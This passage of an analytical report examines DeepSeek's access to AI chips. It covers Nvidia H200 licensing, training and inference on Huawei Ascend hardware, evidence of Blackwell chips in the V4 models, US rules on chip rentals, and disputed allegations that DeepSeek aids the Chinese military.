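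That evaluation predates V4.1-Flash, which narrowed the gap on some tasks. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, DeepSeek reports 74.2% for V4.1-Flash and 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 leads 51.8% to 31.2%. DeepSeek acknowledges that its model also trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hardest problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside tests suggested good performance for the price but did not show a clear lead in ability. In October, DeepSeek released an update that it described as stronger and faster (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026).

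### How much of the lag chips can explain

A simple model shows roughly how chips translate into months. Define a lab's effective compute as the number of operations it can perform multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose that the leading labs increase theirs tenfold each year. This is an assumption, chosen partly because it makes the arithmetic easy. An eight-month lag then corresponds to having 4.6 times less effective compute. If DeepSeek adds H200s to its fleet and keeps its methods the same, it gains

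months gained = 12 × log₁₀((existing chips + added chips) ÷ existing chips)

How much the H200s would add depends heavily on how many chips DeepSeek already has, so the table shows three possible fleet sizes, measured in H200 equivalents.

| Existing fleet | Gain from 10,000 H200s | Gain from 75,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.7 months | 14 months |
| 20,000 | 2.1 months | 8 months |
| 50,000 | 1 month | 5 months |

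If effective compute grows only fivefold a year, every figure rises by about 43%. Difficulties in using many chips together would lower the figures. A delivery like the ones ByteDance and Tencent received would therefore probably help DeepSeek by a few months at most. The full American allowance could in principle close the gap that CAISI measured.

The shortage of chips is large enough to account for the whole lag. The leading American models are trained on tens of thousands of chips, many of them newer and faster than the H200, so DeepSeek's raw hardware disadvantage is probably greater than a factor of 4.6, though its efficient methods make up part of it. Liang's explanation is therefore plausible. It also fits CAISI's results, in which V4-Pro did worst on several long practical tasks of the kind that labs now teach through compute-intensive reinforcement learning.

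But V4.1-Flash is evidence that a lack of good practice tasks was also holding DeepSeek back. Its pretraining took only 1.7 times as many operations as V4-Flash's, yet DeepSeek more than quadrupled its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 within five months. DeepSeek used no new algorithms in post-training and credits essentially all the gains at that stage to better and more varied practice tasks. If so, it could probably have built a stronger model in April with the chips it already had. American labs may have had better practice material earlier, partly because they have more paying users whose failed requests they can learn from. DeepSeek got such examples from its employees and partners.

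The two explanations are hard to separate, because producing good practice tasks also takes computing power. DeepSeek has its models write the tasks, attempt them and check one another's work, and it ran more reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash than before. Engineers who spend months fitting a model onto scarce chips also have less time to improve its data. The chip shortage probably explains most of the eight months, directly or indirectly, but H200s would not let DeepSeek make up all of that time at once, because it would first have to build the cluster, generate the tasks and run the experiments. Its American competitors would meanwhile keep installing newer chips.

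## DeepSeek's other sources of computing power

DeepSeek released V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash in 2026, apparently without any licensed H200s. It runs V4.1-Flash partly on Huawei's Ascend chips, and there is strong evidence that it started both V4 models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has not cleared for China. It is also designing its own chip, and it may have rented computing power abroad, as other Chinese companies have.

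### Running models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has got furthest with Huawei in inference. On 1 December 2026 it disclosed that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial traffic from users of V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read. The wait was short largely because DeepSeek had cached its earlier work on most of the input, so the chips didn't have to repeat it. DeepSeek also chose the sample. Still, these results are good evidence that the chips suit inference.

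DeepSeek had to write a lot of software to get there. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups, so that one group's tokens could travel while another group was computing. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. The paper also works out how fast a chip's links must be for the travelling to cost no extra time in V4-Pro:

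link speed needed (gigabytes per second) ≈ arithmetic speed (trillions of operations per second) ÷ 6.1

By this rule, an Ascend 950 needs about 160 gigabytes per second and an H200 about 320. The H200's links are nearly three times as fast as it needs, and the Ascend's are about twelve times as fast. DeepSeek notes that bandwidth beyond the threshold brings diminishing returns. Link speed is the Ascend's clearest advantage over the H200 on paper, but V4's design leaves much of it unused.

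On 30 September DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six of its software tools. One is TileLang, a programming language for kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. DeepSeek had written most of V4's kernels in TileLang, so this support makes it easier to move the whole model away from Nvidia's CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the partnership as a trade, since Huawei has no leading lab of its own to prove its chips on and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

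### Training on Huawei chips

Training is a harder test because it is vulnerable to breakdowns, it needs extra software to calculate the correction to each parameter, and small numerical errors can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and kept them for inference. Eight months later DeepSeek released V4 in a form adapted for Ascend. Huawei said its processors had done part of the training of V4-Flash, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026). "Part" could mean anything from a brief trial to most of the post-training, and Huawei has a commercial interest in the claim. The Ascend test in DeepSeek's V4 paper neither supports nor weakens the claim, because it reports speed-ups only for generating text, whether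 for users or for reinforcement learning.

According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led group has since given DeepSeek's V4-Pro further training, known as post-training, on 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, which are older than the 950 (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was "full-parameter" training, which adjusts the entire model, whereas methods that need less computing power adjust only a small part. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the same kind of post-training for the V4 family on a large Huawei system.

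At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 26 terabytes of memory during training, or 26 gigabytes for each of the 1,000 chips. If the Shenzhen account is right, even Huawei's older chips can perform complete training steps on a model of this size. But pretraining requires them to run for weeks on far more text. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training.

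DeepSeek apparently intends to try training on Ascend chips again with its next main model, V5. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported the plan on 3 November, citing several industry sources (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The plan fits what Liang told investors in July about Huawei delivering training chips from late 2026. DeepSeek could still fall back on Nvidia chips, as it reportedly did before.

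### How many chips Huawei could supply

If V5 needs as much computation as V4-Pro, and the Ascend 950 runs at 17% of its peak speed, as DeepSeek's H800s did for V3, pretraining would take two months on about 11,000 Ascend 950s or 5,500 H200s. Huawei could probably spare that many Ascends, since they are less than 1% of the output Epoch AI expects from it in 2026. To match the 75,000 H200s that Washington was willing to license to a single buyer, DeepSeek would need about 150,000 Ascend 950s, or a tenth of Huawei's annual output. It would need more if the chips run slower than Huawei promised, as the first products do.

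DeepSeek would also have to compete with much larger customers for Huawei's chips. Reuters reported that Chinese technology conglomerates rushed to order the Ascend 950 after DeepSeek released V4, so the model added to demand for the chips DeepSeek needs. Huawei has around half of China's $50 billion market for AI chips, although Alibaba and Baidu are winning some of it with their own chips.

American controls limit how quickly Huawei can increase production. They keep Chinese chip designers out of the most advanced foreign factories and cut off China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to go further and pass a bill by the end of the year that would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China any of its immersion lithography machines, which print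 the circuits on advanced chips.

### A chip of its own

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was developing an AI chip for inference, citing three people familiar with the matter. They said the project had begun about a year earlier but was still at an early stage, and that DeepSeek was talking to chip-design, manufacturing and memory companies. Two of the sources said it had also been hiring chip engineers without advertising the jobs. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

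The chip DeepSeek is designing isn't meant for training, so it won't replace H200s for that purpose. It could free Nvidia chips for training by taking over their inference work. But a competitive chip typically takes years to design, so it probably won't help soon.

Manufacturing is the bigger problem, and Washington made it worse in November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and a foreign factory has to overcome this presumption to treat them as anything else. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to do that when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, as China does. DeepSeek will therefore probably need a Chinese manufacturer, and would have to compete with Huawei for factory capacity and memory. A DeepSeek chip might make the lab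 less dependent on Huawei without adding much to the total number of AI chips in China.

### Traces of Blackwell in V4

US officials and press reports had alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, but had not published technical evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published such evidence on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which found signs of Blackwell hardware in six Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro.

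DePue's method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who uses the same seed and the same set-up gets the same numbers. An Nvidia chip divides this job among many threads, small tasks that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. A chip with 148 cores therefore arranges the numbers differently from one with 152, even with the same seed. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on inferring this thread count.

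Training changes a model's parameters, but a faint trace of their starting values can survive. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, DePue was able to recover these traces and search about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced them.

Even a very faint trace can give a clear result, because a model has so many parameters. In a simple comparison, the strength of a match is roughly

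strength in sigma ≈ correlation × √(number of parameters compared)

where sigma measures how far a result stands above ordinary random variation. Over a billion parameters, a correlation of only 0.002 would give 63 sigma. With 6 trillion combinations to try, the best match should reach about 8 sigma by luck alone. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance is not a serious explanation.

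The method also correctly identified the hardware used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, including Hopper chips for DeepSeek's V3. The newest readable models from Alibaba and Tencent matched Hopper, not Blackwell.

V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. The evidence is especially good for V4-Flash, because DePue reproduced its starting numbers on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured AMD hardware. He considers that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro. Using AMD's chips would hardly clear DeepSeek, since they also need a licence for export to China.

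### What the traces can prove

The traces identify the hardware that created the starting numbers. Developers normally create these numbers on the machines they use for training, so DeepSeek probably pretrained both models on Blackwell chips. But it could have created the numbers on Blackwell chips and then trained the models on other chips, which would leave the same traces.

Huawei's claim to have done part of V4-Flash's training is compatible with this. DeepSeek could have pretrained the model on Blackwells and then used Ascends for some of the post-training without removing the original trace. The table lists the evidence for each stage.

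| Model | Work | Hardware | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Creating the starting numbers | Nvidia B200 or B300 | Unemployment Labs |
| V4-Flash | An unspecified part of training | Huawei processors | Huawei, in Reuters |
| V4-Pro | Creating the starting numbers | Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | Unemployment Labs |
| V4-Pro | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | Huawei Ascend 910C | Shenzhen government, in James |
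| V4.1-Flash | Inference | Huawei Ascend 950 | DeepSeek, in TechNode |
| V5 | Training, planned | Huawei Ascend | STAR Market Daily, in TechNode |

The traces contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them, because a B200 has the same number of cores and generates the same numbers wherever it is and whoever owns it. DePue says the study does not establish whether anyone broke export controls. No one has reported an American licence to send Blackwell chips to China, so a Chinese data centre full of them would be strong evidence of a violation. Renting a cluster in another country might have been legal at the time.

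The method also cannot distinguish the H200 from the H800 or the H100, because all three leave the same trace. If a future DeepSeek model matched Hopper, that would not show whether the lab had received the H200s that Beijing approved.

DePue also estimated how many chips each model needed, assuming that DeepSeek did all the pretraining on Blackwells. His best estimates are 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash over six to eight weeks, and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro over two to three months. The uncertainty is large, and the full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000. At about $70,000 per chip, a V4-Pro cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 chips would have cost $140 million to $175 million.

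A Blackwell chip has about 2.3 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H200, so 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would provide roughly as much computing power as 4,500 to 5,700 H200s. That is a meaningful amount for DeepSeek and about half of what ByteDance and Tencent each received in the summer, but it is small enough to be consistent with Liang's complaint in July that he was short of computing power.

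The inference code DeepSeek released in December supports both Blackwell and Ascend chips, but this is weak evidence about its own hardware. DeepSeek would want to support Blackwell anyway, because companies outside China run its models on those chips. Nvidia has not made clear how many of its chips have reached Chinese labs without a licence. In Senate testimony in December, Huang said he had probably learned around 2025 that some might be going to China illegally, and McGuire found his answers about quantities evasive.

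The best-known case of alleged diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire, drawing partly on New York Times reporting, writes that Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and that Alibaba was its anchor customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established how many chips went to China or whether Nvidia knew. The case makes it more believable that a Chinese lab could obtain thousands of Blackwells, but McGuire does not connect Megaspeed to DeepSeek.

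### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on an Nvidia chip that it was not allowed to buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American controls applied to sending or transferring a chip to a Chinese company, but a rental moves no hardware because the customer uses the chip over a network. The Wall Street Journal described one such project, in which about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance to use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is over fourteen times DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro.

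DeepSeek could have rented the Blackwells that left traces in V4. Renting would explain how a lab with no known licence used them and, if DeepSeek had more than one supplier, why the two models match different kinds of Blackwell chip. But there is no direct evidence of a rental, and chips diverted to China would leave the same traces.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this route with a rule that it filed for publication on 16 November and put into force three days later. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American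 arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. The exporter or the data centre must get the licence, so DeepSeek's suppliers would bear most of the legal risk.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million. Dividing that by the scores of the H200 and the B300 gives

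12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 B300s

The B300's score reflects its 4-bit speed. For 8-bit training, 760 H200s would provide about 50% more usable computing power than 220 B300s. At the speed of V3's training run, the H200s could repeat V4-Flash's pretraining in about 110 days, or V4-Pro's in well over a year. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network together, so a lab can't assemble a large training cluster from several small ones. Rentals below the threshold would still be useful for experiments and inference.

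A data centre that was already providing more than this to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so any rental DeepSeek had before the rule could still be running in early December. A data centre that continues without a licence could face restrictions on future chip exports.

BIS will review applications case by case, so large rentals remain possible in principle. A Chinese company that wants its own H200s in a foreign data centre still faces a presumption of denial, which is a stricter policy. An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, could help ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their foreign capacity, but it does not help a company that develops language models.

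The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Cloud companies from elsewhere will find it harder to build in those countries, whoever their customers are.

The rule shows early signs of working. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The rule's legal effect on older rentals is less clear. In it, BIS makes claims about whether some earlier arrangements were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". If BIS is right, some companies that rented chips to Chinese labs may have broken the law without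 realizing it.

### How far these sources could replace H200s

DeepSeek hardly needs H200s for inference because Huawei's chips already handle it at scale. Any Nvidia chips this frees can go back to training. Beijing wanted labs to divide the work this way under its July scheme.

Blackwell chips are better than H200s for training, and DeepSeek has probably already used them, but it has no dependable way to get more. The November rule could end any large rental by February unless BIS grants a licence. A lab using illegally diverted chips gets no support from Nvidia and could lose its supply if investigators find the supplier. Ten thousand licensed H200s would match about 4,400 Blackwells, which is more than DePue's best estimates for the two V4 models combined, and DeepSeek could openly base its plans on them.

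Huawei is the only source that could replace H200s for large-scale training, and it has yet to show that DeepSeek can pretrain a leading model on its chips. H200s would therefore be most useful to DeepSeek in 2027, after the deadline for foreign rentals and before Ascend training is reliable. If V5 trains successfully on the Ascend 950, DeepSeek will have much less reason to wait for Washington's permission. If the training fails, DeepSeek will need Nvidia chips when they are harder to rent than they were for V4.

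## The House letter on Nvidia, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

If DeepSeek needs Nvidia chips in 2027, the ban on military use will probably be the hardest part of getting an American licence, because US officials have been accusing the lab since June 2025 of helping the Chinese armed forces. On 28 January 2026, two days before Reuters reported Beijing's approval, the chairman of a House committee also said that Nvidia had helped the lab refine models that the Chinese military later used.

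These accusations combine three claims, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a lot. Nvidia apparently gave DeepSeek technical help, which it did not deny in its public reply. Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have clearly asked for software built on DeepSeek's models. But the claim that DeepSeek itself works for the PLA rests on statements by US officials who have not published their evidence.

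### Why DeepSeek attracts more suspicion than Alibaba

DeepSeek's business is developing language models, so it can't justify buying chips by pointing to shopping, advertising and cloud businesses, as an internet company can. It gives its main models away, so much of what it gained from H200s would end up in files that anyone can download. The PLA also seems to prefer DeepSeek's models. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, although Alibaba publishes many of its models too.

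In Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a senior State Department official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls. The official would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 alleged by the head of another AI company. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s.

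American labs separately accuse DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In 2026 Anthropic said it had identified a campaign by DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs to extract capabilities from its Claude models, and OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment. Both accusers compete with DeepSeek, but they are also best placed to notice unusual traffic on their own services. The January export rule sets no conditions on how a buyer obtained its training data, so the accusation alone would not block a licence, though it gives DeepSeek's critics in Congress another reason to oppose one.

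### The letter to Lutnick

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made his allegations in a four-page letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the committee has posted on its website (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The committee had asked Nvidia for documents about its dealings with DeepSeek, and Moolenaar quotes fragments of them without giving their titles or dates.

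Moolenaar writes that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek greatly improve its training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", or planning the model, its software and its use of the chips together. He also quotes an internal Nvidia report that DeepSeek's V3 model needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for its full training. He concludes that Nvidia's help undermined the export controls by letting DeepSeek get nearly frontier performance out of weaker chips.

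The other fragments date from after DeepSeek had built its models. Nvidia proposed offering DeepSeek as a "NIM", a ready-made package that lets businesses run a model on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's materials also describe using DeepSeek's R1 to write kernels for the attention mechanism. In both cases Nvidia was distributing or using a model that DeepSeek had already published, which may have helped DeepSeek's reputation but did not help it train models.

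The efficiency figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek published the same number in its V3 paper in December 2024, and the wording of both training quotations closely follows that paper. An Nvidia employee may just have been summarising it for colleagues. Moolenaar does not say how long the training would have taken without Nvidia's engineers, so the figure cannot show how much they contributed. He also presents the quotations as evidence of how Nvidia let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1", but the GPU-hours are for V3, the model DeepSeek had built R1 on.

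Nellis reported that the documents cover Nvidia's activities from 2024. That fits the work on V3, but the item about R1 probably dates from later, since DeepSeek released that model in January 2025.

### Whether the help was lawful

Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He accepts that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time and that no public information identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia therefore treated it, in his words, as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". Chip companies routinely help important customers tune their software, partly because customers who have tuned it for one company's chips are less likely to switch. Nvidia said it aimed to strengthen the "ecosystem flywheel" around its chips and to improve its products.

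The chips were probably lawful too, since Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023. The one legal uncertainty is whether the engineers' advice needed a licence, because American export rules cover technical information as well as hardware, and by 2024 the H800 was a controlled chip. That would depend on what the engineers told DeepSeek, which the letter does not describe. But Moolenaar's committee had the records, and he had good reason to mention any violation he found.

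In its reply, Nvidia did not dispute that it had helped. It said China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces, with millions left over, and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Nellis.

This reply does not address Moolenaar's main concern, which is that the PLA can use a model trained on Nvidia chips without owning any of those chips. DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, mostly stored as 4-bit numbers, so it takes up somewhat more than 800 gigabytes. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips have a total of 1,152 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the model. If the PLA has plenty of domestic chips, as Nvidia says, it can run DeepSeek's models more easily.

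Moolenaar asked Lutnick for guidance on the H200 rule that would keep the PLA from gaining the kind of access it had gained through DeepSeek. He wanted strict enforcement even if that stopped H200 exports to China altogether. He also asked for a rule on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, citing tests by the security firm CrowdStrike. The firm found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, but it could not determine why.

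He also requested a briefing by 13 February. BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for China by May, so it evidently did not enforce the rule as strictly as he wanted.

### How the PLA uses DeepSeek's models

The best evidence of military use of DeepSeek is the PLA's purchasing notices, many of which it publishes online. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Moolenaar relied on their study, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so those mentioning DeepSeek are a tiny share of the total.

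*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives more detail about what the units wanted. McFaul and Bresnick work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and have analysed thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the past three years. The table lists the requests in the paper that name DeepSeek.

| Date | What the PLA asked for |
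|---|---|
| March 2025 | A system for cyber training that works with DeepSeek and other models and includes "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100s for research using DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | A system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
| Not given | A system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles |
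| Not given | A model for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems |

The PLA's request from May 2025 involved American chips as well as DeepSeek. One or two H100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model. Sixteen have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the 1.1 terabytes needed to train all of its parameters, so the laboratory may have wanted to adapt the models with its own data. The model was probably partly American too, since "DeepSeek-70B" is likely a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

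A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but not whether the unit received it or whether it works. There is less evidence of actual use. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions, Reuters reported. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this. A senior aircraft designer who had worked on two Chinese fighter jets said his team was using DeepSeek, according to Cheung and Lau.

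Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some praise their low computing needs, but the claims are not always reliable. One paper puts DeepSeek's model at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, a figure OpenAI has never published. Others complain of erratic response times, tests on too few cases and risky tactical suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau describe adoption as "nascent". The PLA is trying DeepSeek for many purposes, but nobody outside China has shown that it depends on the lab's models for anything important.

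### Whether DeepSeek works for the PLA

The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 made much stronger claims than the procurement studies did. The official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, beyond giving them open access to its models. According to the official, DeepSeek had supplied technology services to PLA research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. Reuters could not verify the records. In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson repeated the main accusation on the record in almost the same words, making it a public position of the US government, but gave no new evidence.

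The 150 mentions do not establish that DeepSeek was involved. In the contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, outside contractors, most of them private companies, built the tools. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computing systems mainly use Huawei chips. A contractor can download a DeepSeek model, build a system around it and bill the PLA without paying DeepSeek or even telling it. Moolenaar therefore overstates the study when he writes that the records "confirm" DeepSeek is aligned with the Communist Party.

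The most important part of the accusation is that DeepSeek provided services to PLA institutes, which would mean it was directly involved. No published contract or invoice supports this claim. US intelligence agencies may have better evidence than they can release, and the PLA is unlikely to publicize its most sensitive purchases. DeepSeek has not answered reporters' questions about its military links, which leaves the public record one-sided but is not an admission.

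In 2025 an interagency committee that includes officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. This is the one sign that the evidence persuaded officials beyond the State Department, but the committee's reasons are not public, and it may have acted mainly on the allegations about shell companies.

Moolenaar also points out that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian technology companies to serve the armed forces. Both facts are arguments against licensing sales to any Chinese AI company, including Alibaba and Tencent, so they can't justify treating DeepSeek as a special case.

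### What published weights mean for a licence

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see what users ask and close an account that belongs to an army. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them to a computer with no internet connection and train the model further on secret data. DeepSeek would not know that a PLA unit had done this and could not take the weights back.

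The PLA can use foreign models in the same way. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, judges that the PLA has very likely adapted models from Meta and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Few people would conclude from this that Meta works for the PLA, and the same caution should apply to DeepSeek.

Even if DeepSeek complied with a licence that bars military use, kept the military away from its H200s, refused military customers and secured its data centre, the PLA could still download any model the lab trained on the chips and published. Checks on customers cannot prevent this, so Moolenaar's first recommendation would require a stronger measure. BIS could forbid DeepSeek to publish models trained on the chips, as the rule's clause on model weights might already do, or it could refuse the licence.

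A ban on publishing would stop the PLA from downloading the models, but it would not answer Moolenaar's wider objection. If Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to help the state, officials could ask for the unpublished weights, and perhaps only US intelligence would find out. He writes that sales to supposedly civilian buyers "will inevitably result in a violation" of the military restrictions. No Chinese lab could qualify under that reading, even if it published nothing. BIS evidently reads the restrictions more narrowly, because it licensed sales to Alibaba, whose Qwen models PLA units have also requested.

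### DeepSeek's status on American lists

The interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department never published the decision, so DeepSeek was not listed. Sources told Reuters in June 2026 that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay. China's Foreign Ministry responded on 17 June by accusing Washington of stretching national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). No later report has announced a listing.

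Listing would probably end DeepSeek's chances of buying H200s, because licence applications for companies on the Entity List are likely to fail. The restrictions also cover American software and technology, so Nvidia would need permission to give DeepSeek the kind of help it gave in 2024. DeepSeek might also lose access to rented chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that the freedom to rent chips did not extend to blacklisted companies.

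The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that created it. In December 2025, nine members of Congress, including Moolenaar, asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek and 16 other companies (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion*, 2025). The Pentagon added 17 new parent companies on 8 June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included some companies the lawmakers had named, such as the robot maker Unitree, but not DeepSeek.

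The 1260H list has much less effect on chip sales. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that from 30 June 2026 the list generally prohibits the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies. It does not prohibit Nvidia from selling to them. Tencent had been on the list for about a year when BIS relaxed its H200 policy, according to Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025). It still received a licence.

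| Company | Pentagon's 1260H list | Entity List | H200 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Since January 2025 | Not listed | Yes |
| Alibaba | Since June 2026 | Not listed | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Approved in 2025, not published | None known |

A 1260H listing would still make it riskier for Nvidia to certify that DeepSeek was not a military user. But the unpublished Entity List decision is the greater threat, because the committee has already approved it and Commerce could publish it if relations with Beijing worsened. Before accepting an order from DeepSeek, Nvidia would have to consider that it might not be allowed to deliver the chips or support them afterwards.

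## The dispute over selling advanced chips to Chinese labs

The accusations against DeepSeek are part of a larger disagreement in Washington about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to Chinese labs. A lab that buys H200s can train more models, or bigger ones. Its engineers also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips that they might otherwise write for Huawei's. People who favour sales think this reliance on American technology is worth more to the United States than the computing power it gives away. Opponents think computing power is what China lacks most, and that American companies should not supply it.

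### The case for selling

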